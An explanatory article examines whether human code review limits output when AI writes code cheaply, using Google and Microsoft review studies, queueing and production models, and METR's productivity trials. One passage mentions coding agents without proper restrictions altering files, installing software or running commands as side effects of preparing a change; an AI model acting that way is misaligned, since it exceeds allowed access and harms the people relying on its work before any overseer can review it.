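# Human review as the bottleneck when AI output is cheap to generate

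## What human review is and when it is the bottleneck

In human review, a person examines a piece of work and decides whether to accept it, return it or reject it. An editor does this with a manuscript, a senior lawyer with a junior's contract, and a programmer with a colleague's code. AI systems now draft all of these in minutes, and many people who use them argue that reviewers' time now limits how much gets done, because the systems can produce more than people can check. Software development has the best records for judging this argument, because programmers' tools log each step of a change and who approved it.

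### One change, from request to release

Suppose a user of a calendar program asks for reminders that adjust when she travels to another time zone. A developer agrees that the program should do this, edits the relevant files and runs the automated tests, small programs that run the code and flag any result that differs from the expected one. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows the old and new lines together and lets others comment. A colleague reads it, asks what happens to a reminder set for the hour that the clocks skip in spring, and sends it back. The developer fixes that case and resubmits the change, a step called rework. Once the colleague approves, the developer merges the change, or accepts it into the main version of the code, and users get it with the next release.

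*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the process at Google, where every change must pass review, and draws on logs of some 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016. The author creates a change, checks it alongside the output of automatic analysers and sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer comments, the author replies or uploads a new version, and the reviewer approves the change. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and more than 80 percent of changes needed at most one round of corrections. This process is lighter than its ancestor, the code inspection that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which authors and reviewers went through the code together in one room. Inspections found defects, but they took so much time that most organisations adopted something quicker.

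AI has made the writing step in this sequence faster. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and submits code by itself after an instruction, can draft the time-zone change, add tests for it, run them and open the pull request. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites GitHub's own count that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (2026), Julien Danjou, who runs the merging-tools company Mergify, reports that his team went from 1.3 pull requests per engineer per working day in 2023 to 2.7 in 2026. He also claims that a developer with AI can produce five or six a day, but that is about double his own team's rate, and he sells tools for the problem he describes. Such teams had already automated testing and merging, so there was little time left to save on those steps. People still have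 to spend time deciding whether a request deserves an answer and reading the result. The programmer Armin Ronacher observes in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, though it rarely felt that way while a change was waiting for a reviewer.

### What reviewers are there to do

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code. It also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Defects came fourth, with 14 percent of the comments, while suggestions for tidier or more readable code made up 29 percent. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned small logic errors and five concerned security.

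The gap does not prove that review is bad at catching errors. One comment that stops a data leak may matter more than a hundred about naming, and programmers probably write more carefully when they expect a colleague to read their code, which review comments don't capture. But the interviews suggest that review is limited by how well reviewers understand the code. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that understanding a change was the hardest part, and survey respondents rated defect-finding as the purpose that required the most understanding. AI authorship makes this harder in at least one respect. Reviewers learn over time where a particular colleague tends to make mistakes, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes a language model's competence as uneven and partly random.

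Someone has to judge whether a change should exist, as well as whether it works. Danjou gives the example of a flawless restructuring of code for a feature that the company will drop next quarter. Tests and an AI reviewer that sees only the code would miss the problem, because spotting it requires knowing the company's plans. Teams differ on how much of this judgement belongs in code review. Some of the Google engineers whom Sadowski and colleagues interviewed wanted the design mostly settled before the first review, while others wanted to debate it during review. But when a feature nobody needs takes almost no effort to build, pull request reviewers will likely have to do more of this judging.

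Review also spreads knowledge. The early Google employee who introduced it there mainly wanted developers to write code that others could understand, and catching bugs was a welcome extra. A second reader also meant that knowledge of the code would not leave the company with one person. All but one of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees brought up learning unprompted. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) warns that organisations which see review purely as defect-finding will automate it and lose this shared learning without noticing. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper, instead favours replacing most human review with coding agents. Monperrus expects agents to write explanations and summaries on demand, more reliably than a busy colleague would, but grants that teams would lose some of the informal conversation that passes on habits and tacit knowledge.

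Review also establishes who answers for the result. A pull request records who proposed a change and who approved it, so the team knows whom to ask if the change fails. Treude and Baltes list this accountability as one of five roles that pull requests fill, along with combining changes, reviewing them, recording the reasons for them and letting outsiders contribute. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability among colleagues as a kind of social contract, but felt that it rested on them alone when the reviewer was a language model. Ronacher thinks machines cannot carry responsibility at all, and expects to remain a bottleneck for as long as he carries it himself. Even Monperrus would keep human approval for regulated code, where a named person must bear legal accountability. Accountability looks like the hardest purpose of review to hand over to machines. Approval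 itself takes seconds, and the reviewer's time goes into understanding a change well enough to approve it honestly.

These purposes determine what counts as reviewing capacity, which is the amount of work the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. A reviewer who starts approving changes after a glance gets through more of them but doesn't increase the team's reviewing capacity.

### A test for the bottleneck

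A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the step whose capacity sets the output of the whole process, so that extra capacity elsewhere adds little. Factory engineers have turned this into a test. Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define the bottleneck as the machine to whose speed the performance of the line is most sensitive: speed up one machine slightly, leave the rest alone, note how much more the line produces, and repeat for each machine. Biller, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Bottlenecks in Production Lines with Rework*, write the same condition as

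∂PR/∂pᵢ > ∂PR/∂pₗ for every other machine *l*,

where PR is the production rate of the line and pᵢ is the probability that machine *i*, when it has a part to work on and room to pass it on, finishes that part in one time slot. The other half of the test appears in *Automating Computer Bottleneck Detection with Belief Nets* (2013), which deals with computer hardware: a faster version of any component other than the bottleneck yields no extra output and merely stands idle for longer.

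In software, human review is the bottleneck if more reviewing capacity raises finished output and more generation does not. Finished output means changes that reviewers have accepted and users have received. If a team's coding agents can produce 40 usable changes a week and its reviewers can properly check 20, the team finishes 20. If it hires a reviewer who can check another five, it finishes 25. If it doubles the agents' production instead, it still finishes 20, and more changes wait for review. If it raised its reviewing capacity to 60, it would finish 40, and writing would be the bottleneck again. On real teams, work arrives in bursts and reviewers sometimes run out of pull requests, so extra generation may add a little output even where review is the main limit.

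This test is stricter than the everyday use of "bottleneck". Danjou merged about 330 pull requests in 2025 and was on pace for about 650 in 2026, nearly all written with AI, and by his account every one still needed a human review. He presents the numbers as a sign of pressure on reviewers. But if review had been the binding constraint on his work in 2025, faster writing could not have doubled what he merged. His colleagues may have had time to spare, worked more hours, or read less closely, and the number of merged changes is consistent with any of these. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about pull requests and coding agents, 22 of them written by vendors. A shortage of reviewing capacity was the most common problem, appearing in 35 of the documents. These complaints are good evidence that reviewers feel pressed, but they only weakly support the claim that one more reviewer would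 raise output.

The test is difficult to run properly because, as Kuo and colleagues conceded, nobody can measure these sensitivities on a working production line. They proposed watching for two symptoms instead. A machine is blocked when it has finished a part and has nowhere to put it, and starved when it has nothing to work on. Of three consecutive machines, the middle one is the bottleneck if the first is blocked more often than the middle one is starved, and the last is starved more often than the middle one is blocked. The software equivalent would be authors with finished changes that nobody picks up, next to a release process with little to release. The comparison is imperfect because a list of open pull requests, unlike a factory buffer, never fills up, so authors keep adding to it.

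Biller and colleagues showed that the bottleneck can also move when the share of defective parts changes, even if no machine's speed changes, because defective parts have to be reworked. So if a team switches to a coding agent that makes more mistakes, review might become the bottleneck even if the team has no more changes to write.

### Waits, costs and workloads that are not bottlenecks

A change can wait a long time for review even when review is not the bottleneck. Suppose an author submits a change at five on Friday afternoon and a colleague approves it at nine on Monday after ten minutes' reading. The change waited 64 hours, but if the author had other work to do, the team still finishes as many changes a week as it would with instant approval. A second reviewer working weekends would get this change approved sooner without raising the weekly total. In Google's logs, the median change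 took just under four hours to clear review, yet developers spent an average of only 3.2 hours a week reviewing. Presumably, most of the delay came from reviewers doing other work first.

Whether a wait matters depends on what one is trying to improve. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) ranks one polishing step in chip-making first on an index that accounts for queues, although the step ranks only 44th by processing load. The study treats the step as a bottleneck because it lengthens the time a wafer spends in the factory. That usage is sensible for anyone who cares about delivery speed, but time in the factory is a different measure from the number of wafers finished.

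High cost is easier to separate. A firm that makes medical software pays an outside expert $5,000 to check each quarterly release, and the expert would happily take ten such jobs a quarter. This may be the dearest step in the whole process, and a lower fee would please the accountants, but it would not produce another release. Lawrence and Buss (1995), in *Economic analysis of production bottlenecks*, developed a separate notion, the "economic bottleneck", for resources that qualify on economic rather than physical grounds. Cost limits output in the sense used here only when the money runs out and the firm cannot buy reviewing hours that it would have used. So it proves little about capacity when Monperrus puts review at 10 to 15 percent of developers' working time. (He cites the Google study for this, although the average in its logs comes to 8 percent of a forty-hour week.)

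A heavy review workload can also wrongly suggest that review is the bottleneck. A company that makes thermostat software might have two exhausted reviewers who approve eight changes a week, but every change must then run on a rack of real devices that can test only five a week. A third reviewer would ease the workload, but the company would still finish five changes a week until it bought more racks.

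### Productivity and oversight

"Human review has become the bottleneck" can mean two things. The productivity claim is that a shortage of reviewing capacity limits how much useful work people get out of AI. The oversight claim is that the same shortage limits how safely anyone can deploy AI. Human oversight here means people's ability to notice, stop or correct what an AI system does. The two claims sound alike because both start with too few reviewers and too much to review.

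However, they concern different quantities. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, sampled 3,100 documents in which programmers discuss review and built a causal model from them. The model separates the efficiency of review, or how much a reviewer gets through in a given time, from its effectiveness, or how well the reviewer catches problems. In the model, a heavier load leads reviewers to look less deeply, so they work faster but miss more. The model is a theory built from opinions, and the researchers have not tested it, but if it is roughly right, the same pressure can improve a team's output figures while its oversight gets worse.

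The length of a team's review queue doesn't show whether its deployments are safe. Suppose one team reads every change carefully and has 300 pull requests waiting. Review limits its output, but its oversight is sound. Suppose a second team approves every change it receives. It has no queue and releases daily, so anyone measuring productivity would conclude that review is no constraint, yet nobody on the team could stop a dangerous change.

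Oversight also involves more than review. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* points out that a coding agent without proper restrictions can alter files, install software or run commands as a side effect of preparing a change. The harm may be done before there is a pull request to read, and tighter permissions would do more to prevent it than another reviewer would. Anyone who argues that a shortage of reviewers is a safety problem has to show that human reviewers would have caught the serious errors given the time, and that nothing else would have.

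Monperrus disputes the first of these. He argues that human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of AI-written code, and that they give no real assurance anyway because they approve what looks correct. He rightly calls these objections independent. If reviewers cannot keep up, hiring more of them gets more changes approved, but it improves safety only if Monperrus is wrong about assurance.

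## How limited checking caps output

A team that writes code twice as fast rarely finishes twice as much, and the size of the shortfall depends on how checking fits into the work. Four simple models from computer science, queueing theory and economics estimate this shortfall. Their estimates differ because each model holds something different fixed.

### The hours that AI does not shorten

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented it in 1967 as a limit on what extra processors can do for a program. If the faster part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

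1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a change that needs ten hours of work between request and release, three of them coding. Doubling the speed of coding brings the total down to 8.5 hours, so the team finishes 1.18 times as much in the same time. If coding took no time at all, seven hours would remain, and output would be 1.43 times the old level.

Three hours in ten is a realistic share of the work for AI to speed up. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 percent of the software life cycle, which limits the overall speedup to between 1.33 and 1.54 times. Wang (2026) makes the same calculation for hardware design in *Between Spark and Silicon*. If generating a design takes 20 percent of the time, a generator twenty times as fast makes the whole process 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one would make it only 1.25 times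 as fast.

The law assumes that the other seven hours stay as they were. If AI-written code takes 90 minutes longer to review, the gain from doubling the coding speed is gone. The law can also understate the gain, because people with faster tools often take on different work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents. In its model, people have to think through whatever is new about a task, and the share of the work that is new caps the speed-up, however many agents work on the routine part. But a team can still use agents to get through more routine work in the same time, a point that John Gustafson made about parallel computers in 1988. If a team moved to routine upgrades, with three hours of coding to one hour of everything else, it would finish four times as many if coding took no time, though those upgrades may not be worth as much as its earlier work.

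Amdahl's law also assumes that each step waits for the one before, but Wang points out that real workflows are not serial. A reviewer can read one change while an agent writes the next. When different people handle different steps, doubling the coding speed doesn't increase output if review is already the bottleneck. The seven hours also include meetings, requirements and debugging as well as review. If review takes one of those hours, halving it saves half an hour per change. The ceiling of 1.43 is a good reason to doubt that faster coding alone could make a team ten times as productive, but it doesn't show that review is the constraint.

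### Waiting for a reviewer

Amdahl's law leaves out waiting. Pull requests arrive irregularly and some take much longer to read than others, so a queue forms even when reviewers can keep up on average. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

1 / (μ − λ)

days, where μ is the number of reviews that the team can do in a day and λ is the number of changes that arrive. At ten reviews a day and eight arrivals, a change takes half a day. If arrivals rise by 23 percent, to 9.84 a day, it takes 6.25 days, and the number of open changes goes from four to about 62. The team still finishes every change it receives, so its output has risen by 23 percent too. Output stops growing only at ten changes a day, and long waits set in before that.

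Rework lowers the number of new changes the team can handle. If reviewers return a fraction r of the changes they review, and every returned change comes back for another review, eight new changes a day require 8 + 8r + 8r² + … = 8/(1 − r) reviews. When reviewers return one change in ten, the team must do 8.9 reviews a day, and a change spends a full day in review over all its rounds. When they return one in five, the team must do ten reviews a day, which is its whole capacity, so the average wait keeps growing.

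AI-written code may well raise r, the share of changes returned. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many comments as human-written ones, and 1.92 times as many comment threads that the author had to resolve before submission. If r rose in the same proportion as those threads, from 10 to 19.2 percent, the average time in review would go from one day to 12.5 days, even with no more changes to review. This is only an illustration, since one returned change can carry several such threads. The extra review may also have a benefit, since developers later reverted AI-generated changes less often than human-written ones.

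Slower reading has a similar effect. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues built from programmers' opinions, reviewers who distrust AI code read it more deeply, so they catch more but get through less. When no one can explain the code's design, review is slower and less effective. If each review takes a fifth longer, the team's capacity falls from ten reviews a day to 8.3, and time in review rises from half a day to three days.

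The simple formula assumes a particular amount of variation in how long reviews take. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general one for the wait before a task gets attention:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task.

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c² measures how much task times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). When c² = 1, adding the mean review time gives 1/(μ − λ) again.

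The middle factor matters because AI can make tasks shorter on average but more variable in length. In one of their examples, people need about an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft of the same task takes half an hour, but in 15 percent of cases an error escapes the check and takes up more than two hours of the team's time later. The average with AI is 51 minutes. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the wait before someone starts on it is about 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes by hand. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, waits are shorter with AI, because a team close to its limit gains more from the time saved than it loses from the added variation.

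With the same numbers, a team that receives 1.1 tasks an hour can't keep up by hand. The queue becomes stable only if the team sends at least 61 percent of tasks through the AI route. This works only because checking and later repairs together take less human time than doing the task by hand.

### How reviewers keep the queue short

Real delays usually rise far less than these formulas predict. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 data from the vendor Faros AI, in which AI adoption was associated with 98 percent more merged pull requests and 91 percent longer review times. In the simple queue model, both figures can hold only if reviewers were busy about a third of the time before adoption. A team that had been receiving eight changes a day and could review ten would now receive almost 16, and its backlog would grow by about six a day.

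Spare time probably explains some of the difference. Developers in Google's logs spent only about three hours a week reviewing, so many reviewers can put other work aside when the queue grows. A company can also ask more people to review. But reviewers can instead cope by reading less.

Bartolucci and Vivo work out when it makes sense to do so. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to minimise total costs examines a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

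θ / (κK),

where θ is the cost that an extra hour of review imposes on the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly review removes errors and K is the cost of an error that escapes. In their example, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises θ. The threshold goes from 10.6 to 32.9 percent, so the reviewer now passes a draft with a 30 percent chance of error unread. A draft with even odds of an error still gets a review, but by their formula the time spent on it shrinks from about 46 minutes to 13. The reviewer in this model is neither lazy nor overconfident, and still checks less just when there is more to find.

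*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company under a "2x" mandate, where pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The number of reviews with comments per reviewer stayed flat, so the share with comments roughly halved. AI review and automatic approval cut the wait for human reviewers, but changes took longer overall. Reviewers with little time to spare probably couldn't read twice as many changes as closely as before, though the drop in the share with comments doesn't prove they read less carefully, since some changes may have needed none.

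The simple queue model predicts delay poorly because it treats arrivals and the care taken over each review as fixed. It is more useful for measuring how much work exceeds what reviewers can properly check. A team that receives 16 changes a day and can properly check ten must leave the other six waiting, turn them away or pass them with less than a proper check.

### Replacing human effort with AI effort

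A queue treats each review as a set amount of human work. Economists usually let one input replace another to some extent, and they measure the extent by the elasticity of substitution: the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by one percent. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. With AI effort A and human effort H, both set to 1 at the start and given equal weights, a production function with constant elasticity σ is

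Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, who estimate σ at 0.25, use a function of this kind for each stage between a line of code and a release. At σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same gives (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or 1.21, so output rises by 21 percent. With unlimited AI effort the first term vanishes, and (½)^(−1/3) gives a rise of 26 percent. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity:

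| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling AI effort | Gain from unlimited AI effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

The cap on output also depends on the weights, which are equal here only for convenience. If AI effort had a weight of 0.9, unlimited AI effort at the same elasticity of 0.25 would raise output by 115 percent.

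In this model, a bottleneck can develop gradually. At the start, doubling either human or AI effort would add 21 percent to output, so neither limits output more than the other. Once AI effort has doubled, 1 percent more human effort adds 0.89 percent to output, while 1 percent more AI effort adds only 0.11 percent. Human effort includes design and coordination as well as review, so the scarce input may not be review.

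Gains shrink further at each later stage that needs people. If unlimited code raises the output of the first stage by 26 percent, the output of a second stage with the same elasticity and weights rises by 10 percent, and that of a third by less than 5. A modest tool that helps people prepare releases could therefore benefit users more than a much more powerful one that writes code.

In the model, AI output within a partly automated stage counts only up to the amount that people have reviewed. If AI generates 100 files and people review five an hour, eight hours of review clear 40, and the other 60 don't count until someone reviews them. An AI system whose work is quicker to check lets people review more files per hour, so it raises output more than a system that only generates more files.

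The weak point is the assumption that people's effort at later stages stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues call this a significant simplification, because developers would in practice shift their time between tasks. Suppose a developer spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 reviewing, again with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles her coding speed and she moves about five hours to review, output rises by 35 percent, compared with 21 percent if her hours stay fixed. If AI makes coding take no time and she reviews for all 40 hours, output rises by 152 percent, compared with 26 percent. She gets these gains only if she can review as well as she codes and the work needs more of the same kind of review.

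The elasticity can matter much less if researchers can move time between coding and other work. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* assumes researchers produce eight times as much code and estimates their overall gain at about 2.8 times, with little change across elasticities. If the elasticity is low, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have sped up each remaining hour of coding by more than eight times. This larger speedup offsets the lower value of extra code. The two effects nearly cancel only because the assumed increase in code is about eightfold.

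An elasticity estimated across many firms is also weak evidence about any single team. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that firms which each need inputs in fixed proportions can add up to an economy with a constant elasticity if they use AI in different enough ways. An individual team may therefore face a harder limit than that estimate implies.

### Choosing among many candidates

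Often nobody needs every draft. A chemist looking for a useful molecule, or a developer trying several fixes for one bug, generates many candidates in the hope of a few good ones. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model discovery of this kind, where the checker might be a person, a program that verifies proofs or a laboratory. If each candidate costs g to generate and c to check, a budget B covers

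N = B / (g + c)

candidates, rounded down. With $1,000, a generation cost of $1 and a checking cost of $20, that makes 47. Free generation would raise the number to 50. Halving the checking cost instead would raise it to 90. Once generation is cheap, further progress depends on the cost of checking, and how quickly that cost falls relative to generation also matters for safe oversight.

The formula assumes that someone checks every candidate. Avestimehr and colleagues note that no general rule exists for dividing the budget once a system ranks or filters candidates first. Suppose that one candidate in ten is good. Checking all 47 finds between four and five good ones on average. The developer could instead spend $500 on 500 candidates, let an automatic filter pick 25, and spend the other $500 checking those. If 40 percent of the filter's picks are good, she finds ten. If the filter does no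 better than chance, she finds two or three, and would have done better to generate fewer candidates. Cheap generation is valuable here only if the filter is equally cheap and reasonably accurate.

Extra candidates can do harm when there are too many to check. Wang describes agents that produce more chip variants than engineers or verification tools can inspect, so the number of candidates rises while the number of accepted changes falls. In this setting, computing time and software licences can limit checking, as well as people's attention.

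Another way to save checking time is to check several steps at once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who lets AI find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then checks only the report. If a check takes 20 minutes and AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking every step and repeating those that fail takes 67 minutes on average, against 27 for checking only the report. At 50 percent per step, checking only the report takes longer, 160 minutes against 120, because so many whole attempts fail. The comparison assumes that the final check reveals mistakes from every earlier step, but a polished report could easily hide a badly chosen data set.

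Quicker checks may also let more errors through, and this matters most when good candidates are rare. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of good candidates and 1 percent of bad ones. If one candidate in ten is good, about 9 percent of the accepted candidates are bad. If only one in a hundred is good, more than half of them are bad. Avestimehr and colleagues expect good candidates to become rarer as a search uses up its easy discoveries. Keeping bad candidates out of the accepted set then requires more careful checks, so the same budget covers fewer candidates.

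## Checking one's own AI-written code

The developer who requested an AI-written change normally reads it and decides whether to keep it before it reaches a colleague. This checking uses up part of the time that AI saves, and on some tasks all of it. AI can therefore slow a developer down even on a team with spare reviewers.

### When AI saves time on a task

Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand. With AI, the developer spends a minutes prompting and waiting, and c minutes checking the result. With probability q the result is unusable and she has to do the task by hand after all. On average, AI saves time if

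a + c + qT < T.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Using AI takes 10 minutes of prompting and waiting, plus time to check the code, and the programmer has a 40 percent chance of having to redo the task by hand. The expected time spent redoing it is 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes, so AI saves time only if checking takes less than 60 − 10 − 24 = 26 minutes. If the chance of failure falls to 20 percent, the limit rises to 38 minutes.

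The limit also depends on how well the developer knows the code. With the same prompting time and a 40 percent chance of failure, an expert who could do the task by hand in 30 minutes can spend only 8 minutes checking. A newcomer who would need two hours can spend 62 minutes, but probably also takes longer to check and misses more.

Once the AI has produced a draft, the developer has already spent the 10 minutes of prompting. For the 60-minute task, checking the draft is then better than starting again by hand if the check takes less than 36 minutes. She can therefore be right to finish a 30-minute check even if doing the task by hand from the start would have been faster.

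In the 60-minute example, a 15-minute check still leaves a saving of 11 minutes, so *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) is too strict in arguing that productivity gains are not net gains if they increase the time people spend on oversight. A better objection is that the 11 minutes don't account for later repairs when the check misses an error. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a research review, cites a study in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it.

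### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of whether AI saves time on real work. The trial took place at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway on open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

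For each task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

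Over 246 completed tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger cuts, of nearly 40 percent. The developers were fairly good at telling which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI affected the length. This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

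The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity and kept 84 hours after discarding unreliable ones. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4 percent waiting for it, and some of the rest prompting. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's outputs. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then threw away all the changes and did it himself.

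Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. One developer explained that a certain line had to stay so that the program would still work with older data, and that the model lacked this information. AI slowed the developers more on kinds of task they already knew well. It did not slow them down on tasks where they had predicted it would cut their time by a third or more.

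Some developers may also have used AI too much because they were in a trial. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) points out that developers described their AI use as normal on only 70 tasks, while they were experimenting on 119 and using AI as much as possible on 57. The slowdown was smaller with normal use, but AI still didn't make developers faster.

Lack of practice is another possible cause, but the evidence on it is thin. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks lowers the estimated gain for experienced users from about 25 percent to roughly zero.

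### Why earlier trials found speedups

Earlier randomized trials had found developers working 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. The top figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 56 percent faster, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 21 to 89 percent. The figure of 21 percent comes from a trial inside a company by Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), *How Much Does AI Impact Development Speed?*

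The web server was an unusually good task for AI. It was finished when it passed a set of automatic tests that developers could see, so the tests did most of the checking. Becker and colleagues note that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. In the break-even sum, c and q were both low. The developers were also starting from scratch, so none of them had years of experience with the code.

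*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises a larger set of trials that did involve people's ordinary jobs. In three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, 4,867 developers completed 26 percent more tasks with AI, and the least experienced gained most. Counting finished tasks is a weaker measure than timing a fixed task, because AI may lead developers to split the same work into more pull requests. METR's trial largely avoids this problem because its developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

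Familiarity with the code is a plausible reason for the difference. Most of METR's tasks concerned code that the developer already knew. One METR participant, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes), thought AI had saved him three hours on them. Better tools in the earlier trials cannot explain the difference, because the web-server trial and the three field experiments used models weaker than GPT-4, while METR's developers had stronger ones.

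The standard for finished work also differed. METR's developers worked on projects that required documentation, tests and a consistent style as well as working code. In a preliminary experiment on several of the same projects, METR found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core functionality right but missed some of the other requirements. A trial that checked only whether the code worked would have counted many of those attempts as successes. But the trials differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

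### METR's follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and less mature projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. In METR's estimates, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
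|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with a small slowdown as well as a speedup. METR calls the data very weak evidence about how much AI's effect has grown, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken him 20. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation further.

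These gaps most likely make AI look less useful than it was, since the missing developers and tasks were the ones with the highest expected gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for them and arrives at a speedup of about 20 percent. It gives the missing tasks half the weight and bases its figure for missing developers on the largest effect for any participant. Its author chose these assumptions to favour high speedups and does not offer the result as a best guess.

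The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A few months later, he found it much harder to believe that AI was still slowing him down, because the models had improved so much.

Coding agents have also made time harder to measure. Some developers in the follow-up worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Waiting counts for very little in the break-even calculation if a developer has other useful work to do. Checking still takes her full attention. If she runs three agents at once, their running times overlap, but she has to check the three results one after another.

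Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents more than double the output of researchers at Anthropic, but he assumes that each line of code is as good as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Trials of coding agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that the productivity studies it reviews all examine older tools, which complete lines of code or answer questions in a chat. METR's first trial is a partial exception, because developers used Cursor's agent on 55 percent of the tasks where they could use AI. Few controlled experiments have isolated the effect of agents, and the ones from 2026 are small.

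*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of these studies, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. It randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1, and no group worked without AI. The students with agents finished sooner and met more of the requirements. But they did much worse than the chatbot users on questions about their own code, even though the agent had shown them its edits to accept or reject.

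Next, all the students had to add features to their games with only the chatbot's help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete games. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who pasted in prompts and accepted edits automatically understood the least.

The students did not know that anyone would test their understanding, and a developer who expects to maintain the code might read it more closely. More reassuringly, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites a controlled experiment in which developers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend. Still, the students' results suggest that finishing a first version faster can mean spending more time on repairs later, which a trial that ends with the first version will not measure.

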